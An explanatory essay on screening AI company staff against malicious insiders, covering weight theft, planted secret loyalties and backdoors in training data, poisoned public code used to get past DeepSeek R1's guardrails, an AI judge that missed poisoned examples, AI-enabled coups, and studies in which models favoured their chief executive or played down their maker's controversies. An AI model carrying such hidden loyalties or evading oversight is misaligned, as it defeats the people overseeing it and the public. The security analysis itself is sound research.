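# Keeping malevolent actors out of AI research: screening, the make-up of the workforce and the limits of selection

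## What screening AI researchers means, and what it is meant to prevent

Screening is any assessment that an organisation uses to decide whom to hire, promote or give access. In artificial intelligence, it covers checks on the people who build and run the most capable general models at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is meant to keep those models, and the knowledge of how to make them, away from people who would misuse them. The companies accept that this risk exists. *Foundational Security Practices*, published by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, warns that a firm's personnel can threaten the security of frontier AI and recommends programmes to detect such threats. There is far less agreement on how much selecting people can reduce the risk.

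Screening concerns insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge, including contractors. A malicious insider intends to misuse that access, whatever the motive.

### What an insider can do

An outsider who wants to steal from a frontier AI company, or tamper with its models, usually has to break in first. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders already have valid credentials and are familiar with the company, so they don't need an elaborate intrusion. Five kinds of harm matter most.

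An engineer with permission to read a trained model's weights, the numbers it has learned, could copy the files and pass them to a foreign government, for instance. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, argues that this would leave the thief almost free to abuse it. The company could no longer monitor how anyone used the model or close an account, and the thief could retrain it to drop its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, compares the danger to that of models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, except that a stolen model may have none of the mitigations.

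An insider who can use the model at work does not need to steal it. Companies run their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities in cyberattack, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. For testing, companies also give some staff "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. An employee with such a version could ask it to plan an attack on a hospital's network, a request that the public version should refuse. Inside access adds little if the public model is easy to trick and nearly as capable, so Delaney and colleagues want companies to compare internal models with public ones.

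Altering a model's training is harder to notice than either. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text, much of it public, and then refine its behaviour on smaller, mostly private sets of examples, a stage called post-training. Outsiders can tamper with the public text. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories, which gave users a way past the guardrails of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Outsiders can also skew post-training a little, for example by rating a chatbot's bad answers highly, but most tampering at this stage requires an insider. A contractor who prepares the examples could add some that teach a coding model to leave security holes whenever it recognises software belonging to the US government.

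The most serious form of such tampering is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models could not scheme on anyone's behalf in this way, but that they might be able to in the near future. A company cannot count on catching the tampering by inspecting the data, so it has to rely more on the people who handle the data. In Phantom Transfer, an experiment Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

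A deployed model also follows standing instructions, which its operator writes in ordinary language and can change without retraining the model. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) mentions a malign insider who injects instructions that make a deployed system act harmfully. For example, someone with permission to edit a popular chatbot's instructions could add a line that makes it favour one candidate whenever a user asks about an election.

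Finally, an insider can carry away know-how, much of it in memory. A researcher who has seen which training methods worked can repeat them for a new employer without copying any files. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV in November 2026, describes how anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI disputes part of this. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian account of the same reporting, the company says that the shared code store does not contain the weights and that separate, restricted systems protect its most sensitive projects. Of the five harms, this one is the hardest to distinguish from ordinary working life, since engineers change jobs often and take their experience with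 them.

Banerjee and Aarne treat executives and junior engineers as separate problems. A chief executive may never touch the training data, but can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that follows. Checks on new recruits do not address that risk. A junior engineer has none of that authority, but works directly on the data and the model weights and attracts less attention.

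### The people whom screening might aim at

At least five kinds of people could cause the harms above, though discussions of insider risk often treat them all as one type of "bad actor". Different checks might expose each kind.

| Kind of person | What leads to the harm | What might reveal it | What the person could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent | Strongly elevated "dark" traits: narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism | Assessment of character; accounts from people who have worked with them | Checks of identity, finances and criminal record |
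| Ideologically driven | A cause that seems to justify the act | Questions about convictions and what the person would do for them | Checks of finances; tests for dark traits |
| Recruited or coerced | Money, threats or an appeal to loyalty from an outside party | Checks of debts, foreign contacts and travel | Questions about values, if the approach comes later |
| Aggrieved | A quarrel with the employer, which normally begins after hiring | Attentive managers; reports from colleagues; monitoring | Almost any check at the point of hiring |
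| Careless | Haste, or ignorance of the rules | A record of security violations; tests of secure working habits | Any question about intentions, since theirs are good |

Banerjee and Aarne's account and that of Delaney and colleagues both include ideology, grievance and foreign recruitment, but neither singles out personality. Martin and Mercer write that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism go with only a slightly higher risk of harmful behaviour by insiders. Careless people also belong on the list because harm does not require intent. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) uses a definition of insider risk that covers access a person misuses "wittingly or unwittingly". An engineer who reveals a password in response to a forged email may give an attacker the same access as one who sells it.

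A check designed for one kind of risk can miss another. A researcher who has no debts, no foreign ties and a clean record, but has come to believe that every model should belong to the public, will pass an investigation designed to find spies. She may also score low on every dark trait, because her reason for wanting to leak the weights is close to altruism. A second researcher may have decent values and a parent living under a government that is willing to threaten him. He will pass an interview about ethics, and there may be nothing wrong until the threat arrives. The categories also overlap, since a resentful employee is easier to recruit.

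AI companies already train their staff to expect approaches from spies. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* (October 2026) describes a scenario that OpenAI has put to its employees, in which a stranger with a child strikes up conversations with a colleague at a San Francisco playground and turns out to be a spy. The article also reports warnings about offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés and attempts at seduction. The employee in the playground scenario might have passed every check when hired.

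When someone becomes a threat may therefore matter as much as what type of threat they are. According to Martin and Mercer, most *known* insiders who did harm turned after they joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common. If that holds for AI companies, even a perfect test at hiring would miss most harmful insiders. However, the finding covers only people who were caught, and Martin and Mercer note that the most capable insiders may never be discovered. Patient infiltrators are especially likely to go uncounted, so the true share of harmful insiders who arrive with bad intentions could be higher.

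### Security vetting and values screening

Proposals to screen AI researchers tend to mix security vetting with values screening, which is quite different. Security vetting investigates a person's identity, record, finances, foreign ties and susceptibility to pressure, while values screening tries to find out what a person cares about and would be willing to do.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for bringing government-style vetting into AI companies. Gekker and colleagues write that an ordinary commercial background check typically covers only criminal records and past employment. A government clearance also covers financial stability, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, patterns of mental health treatment and social media activity. Applicants fill in long forms and give fingerprints, and some may face a polygraph. A false answer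 can have legal consequences beyond the loss of the job. The investigator is trying to find out whether applicants are who they say they are, whether they have debts they cannot repay, whom they know abroad and for whom those people work, and whether anyone could blackmail them.

The case for screening has limits. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked adapted background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not include them among their ten most important priorities. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, but it does not name vetting among the recommendations that help that business.

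Values screening would ask candidates other questions, such as what they would do if a manager told them to hide a test result from the public. It might also ask whether they would ever release a model's weights against the company's wishes, and for what reason, or whether they would be tempted, if they could, to give a model a concealed preference for their own side in politics. These are examples, not a standard list. The closest thing to a framework is Martin and Mercer's model of trustworthiness, which has four parts: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Ordinary hiring assesses competence. Values screening mostly assesses intentions and integrity, but it also needs some evidence of consistency, because a single interview shows only what the candidate said that day.

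The two practices rely on different kinds of evidence. A bank can confirm a debt and a border agency can confirm a journey, but no office keeps a record of what someone would do if tempted. The most obvious source is the candidate, who wants the job and so has a reason to mislead. Values screening also has to settle whose interests count. Martin and Mercer define benign intentions as a will to act in your best interests or those of your organisation. An engineer willing to make an AI system secretly loyal to the chief executive meets that definition from the chief executive's point of view, but the public would want screening to reject him.

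Either practice can also miss people because nobody applies it to them. Martin and Mercer remark that many technology companies give fine-tuning, which shapes how a model behaves, to poorly paid gig workers "whose ethical values are largely unknown". If the concern is tampering with post-training data, a company that interviews its research scientists at length but takes on such workers through an agency has screened the wrong people.

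### Where screening fits in personnel security

Personnel security deals with the risk from people an organisation has chosen to trust. Paul Martin, who used to head the British government body that advised on protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote an article mainly about AI systems that might betray an organisation's trust. It starts from a model of how organisations protect themselves against humans, which sorts the measures into three groups.

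*Pre-trust measures* come before the organisation gives someone access. For a job applicant, they normally include checks of identity documents, criminal records, education and work history, and possibly a search for serious financial or psychological vulnerabilities and links to hostile groups. *In-trust measures* apply while the person has access. They include confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns, software that flags unusual network behaviour or blocks the removal of data, and aftercare, which means continued attention to staff. *Foundations*, such as governance and culture, support both. A colleague's warning is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it, or if people who raise concerns suffer for doing so.

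Screening usually means a pre-trust measure, but the boundary between pre-trust and in-trust is less clear in practice than in the model, because companies extend trust in steps. An engineer may join to work on a billing system and three years later have access to unreleased models, often with the old permissions still in place. Security specialists call this build-up of permissions privilege creep. Each promotion or new permission is a new decision to trust someone, and so a natural time to screen them again. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating background checks periodically and whenever a person's access changes significantly. Continuous vetting, the repeated or automatic checking of people who already have access, extends screening fully to the in-trust group.

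Other defences do not depend on judging anyone's character. A company can limit how many people may read the weights, require two people to approve a sensitive change, or compartmentalise information so that each person has only the part their job requires. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders under means, motive and opportunity. Vetting deals with motive, while access controls and monitoring deal with opportunity. They add that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, especially from foreign agents. Martin and Mercer write that many of the field's established methods rest on limited evidence and that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable signs that someone is becoming a threat.

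### What the evidence has to settle

Whether and how to screen AI researchers depends on whether anyone can identify the dangerous ones beforehand. That depends partly on how well tests and investigations work, and partly on how many applicants intend harm. If very few do, even a good test will flag many harmless people for each dangerous one it finds.

Even if the test works, excluding the people it identifies may not lower the risk. A foreign intelligence service that loses one candidate can send another or approach someone already inside, and no hiring policy stops an outsider from poisoning public data. But if one person with the right access can cause a very large harm, keeping out only a handful of people may prevent it.

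Gekker and colleagues favour stricter vetting but concede that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research, create single points of failure and make an organisation less attractive to talented people. Screening would also harm people it wrongly excludes, and suspicion of foreign ties would seriously affect an industry in which, as Mint reports, China supplies much of the top talent.

The last question is who may decide. Governments hold records and legal powers that companies lack. Companies know their own work better, but the executives who would choose the criteria are also insiders, and they have more power than anyone they would screen.

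## The argument that a few ill-intentioned people could do great harm

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argued that people should have their character checked before they gain great power. They wrote that cruel and manipulative people often rise to power, that some of them have used it to cause the worst catastrophes in history, and that advanced technology could let others do irreversible damage. Since the most dangerous of these people hide their character, society needs a test that they cannot cheat. Althaus and Baumann mostly had heads of government and chief executives in mind. Engineers at an AI company hold a different kind of power, so it is not obvious how much of the argument applies to them.

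### What malevolence means

Althaus and Baumann define malevolence through the dark tetrad, a set of four personality traits. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance, with a craving for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering. People high in one trait tend to be high in the others. In 2018, the psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed that a general tendency, the Dark Factor or D, underlies all of them, much as general intelligence underlies performance on many mental tests.

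Most people show dark traits in small ways, such as flattering a boss or enjoying the sight of a politician they dislike tripping over his words. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people who show clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark traits, such as someone who would kill a former friend to consolidate power.

Clinical diagnoses are a poor way to identify this group. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a common scale, combines two clusters of symptoms, the first covering cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the second covering impulsiveness, sudden anger and a lack of realistic goals. People high in the second cluster often get into trouble early. Althaus and Baumann think that someone high in the first cluster and low in the second is probably more dangerous than someone high in both, because a person with good self-control can avoid exposure. A researcher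 who spent four years building a reputation for reliability before copying a model's weights would fit that description, and would probably have no psychiatric or court record.

### How common the traits are, and who gains power

*What is malevolence?*, a later essay on the same subject, collects estimates of how common dark traits are. Its figures for psychopathy come from a meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), and those for narcissistic personality disorder come from a US survey that Trull and colleagues analysed in 2010.

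| Trait and yardstick | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all instruments together | 11,497 adults, various Western countries | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, Psychopathy Checklist-Revised only | General adult population | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy | Certain professional groups, including managers and executives | 12.9% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, where at least one symptom causes problems | 43,093 US adults | 6.2% |
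| Narcissistic personality disorder, where every counted symptom causes distress or impairment | The same US adults | 1.0% |

The last two rows describe the same people, but the estimate changes sixfold depending on the definition. The 4.5% figure is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9%. *What is malevolence?* gives a final estimate of at least about 2% for each disorder.

Questionnaires that ask about particular wishes give higher numbers. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered a short survey designed to measure D. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to go to hell with them. More than a fifth said they would take a punch to make sure that someone they disliked took two. Some of them were surely joking, and agreeing with a sentence is very different from hurting anyone. But people usually have more reason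 to hide such wishes than to invent them.

Some evidence suggests that dark traits help people gain power. All four correlate with wanting it. People high in Machiavellianism plan far ahead, and narcissists often seem charismatic at first. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2010 study by Babiak and colleagues, which found that psychopaths in business managed people poorly and got bad reviews from subordinates. Yet they communicated well, and their supervisors sometimes rated them highly. If that is typical, the people who decide on promotions see more of their strengths than their faults. Maier and colleagues found in 2022 that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on D than German students, on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect may be modest in ordinary workplaces, though. A study that followed 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising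 others.

None of these samples consists of AI researchers. *What is malevolence?* lists the distribution of dark traits among AI developers as an open question, so applying the 12.9% figure to the managers of an AI company is guesswork.

The same essay adds that people with strong dark traits can have sincere moral convictions, which makes screening for values considerably harder. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism. Psychologists also describe "communal narcissists", who see themselves as exceptionally caring and want others to admire them for it. *What is malevolence?* reports that some of its contributors took up the subject after dealing with narcissistic and Machiavellian people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible. A candidate like this could truthfully tell an interviewer that he wants AI to benefit everyone, while also believing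 that only he is fit to control it.

### What such a person could do with advanced AI

Althaus and Baumann describe several dangers. A reckless person in charge of building a very powerful AI would be more likely to ignore warning signs. Someone comfortable making threats would make conflicts more likely to escalate, and AI systems might learn to do the same. A sadist could use the technology to cause suffering on a scale never possible before. In the extreme case, a dictator with an obedient AI and some way to escape death might rule forever. Althaus and Baumann also worry about the people whose feedback teaches an AI how to behave, because their values could shape everything the system does later.

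They call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as arms races "fairly weak", and say they are only somewhat confident in the connection. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, finds the argument plausible in its short profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, but says it is unclear how large the problem is compared with others.

Their essay also doesn't explain how someone working at an AI company could take control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how this could happen. A coup normally needs many soldiers to obey the plotters and many officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse. The paper argues that sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

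They describe three ways AI would make this easier. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that openly obey them and nobody else. Senior people at an AI company could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons design, until they had more power than anyone could check. Or the leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties to themselves into the model.

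Suppose a chief executive has two trusted engineers train a model to protect his interests while behaving normally in every test. An army buys the model to control its drones, and it passes the army's checks too. Months later, when the executive moves against the government, the drones act for him. He needed help from the two engineers but not from any soldiers. If the model also helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them without anyone else having to know.

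A disposition counts as a secret loyalty only if it is both hidden and deliberate, but AI systems can also favour the powerful without anyone intending it. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), researchers asked eight frontier models for recommendations about an investment, changing only the two sentences of their instructions that said whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The results suggest that models working for the chief executive made choices that served the executive's personal incentives, although nobody had told them to. Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems also play down controversies about the companies that made them. Neither finding is evidence of a secret loyalty, but if models already have such biases by accident, an inspector who notices one will find it harder to tell whether someone put it there.

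In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant pointed out that people who use AI to seize power would also make it much easier for an AI with aims of its own to take power for itself. They have to trust the AI with the job, and they cannot easily have other humans keep it under control at the same time.

The coup argument depends on AI being able to do work that coups now need people for, and on governments and armies giving it that work. Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models could not yet scheme on someone's behalf. So the argument is mostly about future systems, although companies are already hiring and promoting the people who may build them.

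### Why Althaus and Baumann want a test that nobody can fake

Most measures of dark traits are questionnaires or interviews, and a clever person can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann therefore want what they call manipulation-proof measures, and consider several. Former colleagues could rate the person, but he may have charmed them or could bribe them. Private investigators could look into his past. A few tests infer personality from how someone performs a task, without revealing which trait is being measured, but they seem to have low validity.

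Malevolent people might find brain scans the hardest test to cheat. But to develop such a test, researchers would first need scans of people known to be malevolent, and most of the psychopaths they can study are in prison. A test based on prisoners could easily miss malevolent people who have never been caught.

Althaus and Baumann want such a test for its accuracy, and also because a result that everyone trusted would turn private suspicions into common knowledge. Many people suspected early on that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but saying so was dangerous, and supporters could dismiss the accusation as slander. Althaus and Baumann compare the test's role in hiring to that of a security clearance, and think it could be useful even if only a few companies adopted it.

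A test with that much authority would also be valuable to a tyrant, and Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. It would also flag some harmless people and miss some malevolent ones. Nobody has built such a test. *What is malevolence?* finds no measure that is safe from manipulation by an intelligent, well-adjusted person, and describes self-report surveys as "pretty useless" for finding the most malevolent people when the stakes are high. There may also be little commercial demand for a test, since psychopathy and narcissism can help a company negotiate or win over the public.

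### The chance that at least one person is malicious

The argument doesn't need AI companies to be full of dangerous people. If one person with the right access can do enormous harm, what matters is the chance that there is at least one. Let *p* be the chance that any given person with access is malicious. The chance that this person is harmless is then 1 − *p*. If *n* people have access, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one malicious person is whatever remains:

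1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody knows the value of *p* at an AI company. The table starts from an illustrative value of 0.1%, or one person in a thousand.

| People with access (*n*) | Chance that each is malicious (*p*) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | about 39% |
| 500 | 0.1% | about 39% |
| 50 | 0.1% | about 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | about 5% |

Halving the number of people with access gives almost the same benefit as halving the share of malicious people, and it is easier in practice. A company that cuts access from 1,000 people to 50 brings the chance down to about 5% without learning anything about anyone's character. To get the same result by screening alone, it would have to keep out 19 of every 20 malicious applicants. However, the 950 people who lose access may find their work harder.

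*p* is much smaller than the share of people with dark traits. At a prevalence of 2%, a company of 1,000 would employ about 20 people with psychopathy, and most of them would presumably never sabotage anything. *p* also includes people with no dark traits, such as a spy or someone acting under threat. The formula gives the chance that a malicious person is present, which is higher than the chance of a disaster because that person still needs the skill and the opportunity.

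The formula also assumes independence, meaning that one person being malicious doesn't change the odds for anyone else. That is doubtful in a workplace. An intelligence service may place several agents, friends recommend friends for jobs, and one bad decision by management can embitter a whole team. Suppose that malicious people always came in pairs. A company of 1,000 would then consist of 500 pairs, each with a 0.1% chance of being malicious, and the chance of at least one malicious person would fall from 63% to 39%. But the average number of malicious people would be the same, so companies that had any would tend to have more of them. This matters for a rule that two people must approve each change to a model. With independence, two employees picked at random would both be malicious only once in a million times, but the rule looks much less safe if the two who approve a change joined the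 company together.

### Whether dictators tell us anything about researchers

Althaus and Baumann rely heavily on Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who are weak evidence about people who train AI models. They admit that such leaders may seem unusually cruel partly because historians look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. The conditions also differ, because revolutions and lawless regimes favour people who are willing to betray and kill their rivals, while an AI company mostly promotes people for technical results and for getting products released.

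*What is malevolence?* argues that even if the people in control of very powerful AI were only as malevolent as the general population, there would still be a real chance that one of them would behave malevolently. That seems right, but dictators did their harm through armies, police forces and parties with huge numbers of willing members. A researcher has none of these, so the comparison holds only to the extent that AI can replace them. The coup argument is therefore a stronger reason than the history to worry about a few people at an AI company.

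### Fanatics and psychopaths

Ideology may be a greater danger than individual personality. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain of their moral and factual beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including brutal violence. It identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. Althaus and Baumann conceded in 2020 that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individuals' personalities.

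They gave several reasons for studying personality anyway. Tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability, while hardly anyone works on malevolence. Dark traits are also associated with support for political violence, so the two problems overlap. Finally, leaders interpret the ideologies they inherit. Khrushchev and Gorbachev, for example, broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm.

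Researchers may have reason to choose a topic because it is neglected, but that gives a company no reason to prefer a personality test to questions about belief, because the company wants to know which kind of person is more likely to misuse its models. The overlap between fanaticism and dark traits is a better reason to use a personality test, but the test would help only with fanatics who have those traits, and a person with a cause may have none. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes a sadist, who enjoys inflicting suffering, from a fanatic, who may believe that it is morally good to inflict it on wrongdoers.

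Screening for fanaticism is difficult because someone has to decide what counts as fanatical. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian doctoral student in sociology objected that danger can also come from people who are confident that their worldview is rational and benevolent. The student cited the killing of between 500,000 and 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western governments encouraged while speaking of freedom. One of the essay's contributors replied that fanatical anti-communism had driven those killings, in violation of liberal principles. Whoever is right, an AI company that screened for dangerous convictions would probably find them easier to see in outsiders than in its own mission.

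### Founders, institutions and power

Even a perfect test of new recruits would miss a company's founder, because he never applies for a job there. Althaus and Baumann want to screen chief executives, and note that candidates for very powerful positions have a reason to offer proof that others can trust them. That is true when a board is choosing between outsiders, but a founder who already controls the board has no such reason, and nobody in the company can make him take the test. Only an investor or a government with some power over him could screen him. Otherwise, protection has to come from rules that bind him whatever his character. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose such measures, including audits for secret loyalties and sharing access to the strongest systems among several parties.

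A more general objection is that institutions matter more than character. Power can corrupt people who were decent when they got it, and a test beforehand would miss the change. Althaus and Baumann accept much of this. They write that many of the best defences against malevolent leaders probably exist already in the form of checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy itself.

In a reply to critics, a contributor to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* agrees that no single factor explains an atrocity, but holds that the values of whoever has the power matter most. If AI becomes far more capable than people, the gap in power between those who control it and everyone else could become almost unlimited. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether institutions will still be able to restrain the people who control the most powerful systems. A chief executive's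 character matters less as long as courts, regulators and colleagues can stop him, but it matters a great deal if AI systems replace enough of the people who could refuse his orders. While institutions still work, strengthening them looks more useful than screening, partly because they also restrain people whose dangerous traits no test has found.

### Harm from people who mean well

People with access can do harm even if they mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everybody. If they all act on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one person needs to overestimate its benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's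 curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overvalued the item.

Ten researchers might all learn how to remove a model's safeguards. Publishing the method would help other scientists study the weakness, but it would help criminals more. Nine of the researchers see this, but the tenth honestly thinks that openness will do more good, and publishes. If each has an independent 5% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is about 40% by the formula above (these numbers are also only illustrative). All ten could pass a test for dark traits and an interview about their values. The risk again grows with the number of people who have access, so limiting access also helps against honest mistakes.

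Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. A researcher who follows it would not publish if most of the others who could publish had decided not to. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not apply to all agents, and that people who know their judgement is fallible can allow for it by acting more cautiously. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle.

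Whistleblowers often act alone. An engineer at an AI company who discovers that two colleagues are training a model to serve the chief executive may have to go to a regulator against the wishes of everyone she works with. A strict habit of conformity would discourage her as well as a researcher who wants to publish a dangerous method. But if she is wrong, she does less harm, because the regulator can investigate and drop the matter, while nobody can take back a published method. *What is malevolence?* recommends rewarding whistleblowers and paying their legal costs as one way to limit malevolent people in power.

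## How well tests of character identify dangerous people

Althaus and Baumann wanted a test of character that nobody could fake. For decades employers have used tests that people can fake, and psychologists have compared the scores with how people behaved at work. They usually report predictive validity, the correlation between a test score and later behaviour. A correlation of 0 means that the scores carry no information about behaviour, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. For misconduct at work, most tests of character have a predictive validity between 0.1 and 0.4. At a correlation of 0.2, about 56% of people with worse-than-average scores also behave worse than average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

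Researchers have mostly studied whether these tests predict theft from employers, absence, lateness and rule-breaking, because those are common enough to count. Stealing or sabotaging an AI model is very different from taking money from a shop till, so a test that predicts one may not predict the other.

### Integrity tests

An integrity test is a questionnaire that employers give to applicants to find out how likely they are to break the rules. In overt tests, applicants answer direct questions about dishonesty, such as how many employees steal or whether a manager should sack someone for taking home a stapler. Some overt tests also include questions about what the applicant has stolen. Personality-based tests disguise their purpose. Applicants answer questions about traits such as reliability, carefulness and getting on with people, and the employer infers from the answers how they will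 behave.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled the evidence on both types of integrity test in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), written for a US defence centre that studies personnel security. They later published the work in a journal as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). They contacted the publishers of all 43 tests then known to be in use in the United States and collected 665 correlations covering 576,464 data points. About three-quarters of the correlations came from service industries, especially retail, and more than 400 came from unpublished material.

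Across all these studies the average correlation with misconduct was 0.47, but that figure combines well-designed studies with poorly designed ones. The studies most relevant to an employer tested job applicants and then recorded misconduct that other people detected after they were hired. In these, overt tests had a correlation of 0.39 with misconduct in general, and personality-based tests had one of 0.29, based on 62 correlations from 76,835 applicants. For theft alone, the correlation for overt tests was only 0.13. Ones and colleagues thought this might be too low because records of theft are unreliable, but they calculated that even if the records were very unreliable, correcting for this would raise the correlation only to about 0.20.

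Other study designs produced much higher correlations. Among 27,887 employees who took an overt test and also reported their own misconduct, the correlation was 0.99. It was probably that high because the two measures overlap. Someone who says on the test that everybody steals a little, and then admits to stealing a little, has given much the same answer twice. The same doubt applies to *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse*, by Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones, which found correlations of 0.34 to 0.51 between test scores and the abuse that students and employees admitted to. All the studies it covered measured test scores and abuse at about the same time.

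Twenty years later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules about which studies to include. It used 104 studies, about half from test publishers and half from other researchers, and its validity estimates were lower throughout.

| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
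| Misconduct, all studies | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that people admitted to | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct known from other evidence | 0.32 | 0.15 (employee records); 0.11 (other people's reports) |
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The results also seemed to depend on who did the research. For job performance, studies by test publishers averaged 0.27, and other studies averaged 0.12.

A dispute followed in the same journal. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected that the new analysis used only part of the available data and included some scales that were not integrity tests. Test publishers also replied, in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They took the new results as confirmation that the tests are meaningfully related to misconduct,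 and attributed the more cautious conclusions to the limited scope of the analysis.

Van Iddekinge and his co-authors replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the excluded studies compared integrity tests with polygraph results and found correlations as high as 0.80, but these correlations are not evidence of how people later behaved.

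Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, doubted that this explains the gap. They compared the two analyses on the studies most relevant to hiring, which tested applicants, followed them over time and did not rely on their own admissions. They concluded that neither the rules for excluding studies nor the statistical corrections were likely to account for the difference. Nobody could identify the actual cause because neither team had published a full list of the figures it used.

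An AI company should probably expect a correlation nearer the lower estimates, because it cares about acts that people will not admit to. Those estimates may be somewhat too low, since a thief who is never caught counts as honest in the records. Ones and colleagues did find a correlation with misconduct of 0.68 in the most complex jobs, higher than in simpler work. But that figure came from 21 correlations and only 2,246 people, it did not separate admissions from other evidence, and they treated the result as a trend that might not hold. A correlation of about 0.2 with serious misconduct is a reasonable guess.

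### Questionnaires about dark traits

Integrity tests were built to find unreliable employees. Questionnaires about dark traits come closer to what Althaus and Baumann mean by malevolence. Respondents mark how far they agree with statements, such as that it pays to flatter important people.

O'Boyle and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad*, pooled 245 samples with 43,907 participants, three-quarters of them from the United States. The triad consists of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy; psychologists later added sadism to the group. Narcissism correlated at 0.43 with misconduct at work, Machiavellianism at 0.25 and psychopathy at 0.07. All three had little relation to job performance.

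The figure for psychopathy is surprisingly low, given that people fear this trait most. One possible reason is that many of the samples consisted of police officers, soldiers and prison guards. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that a psychopathic police officer might not steal or waste time online, but might provoke a suspect to have an excuse for violence, which a standard list of workplace misconduct would miss. Such a list could also miss a researcher who tampers with training data but is otherwise reliable at work. A newer meta-analysis, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, again found that people with stronger psychopathic traits performed their tasks less well and misbehaved more.

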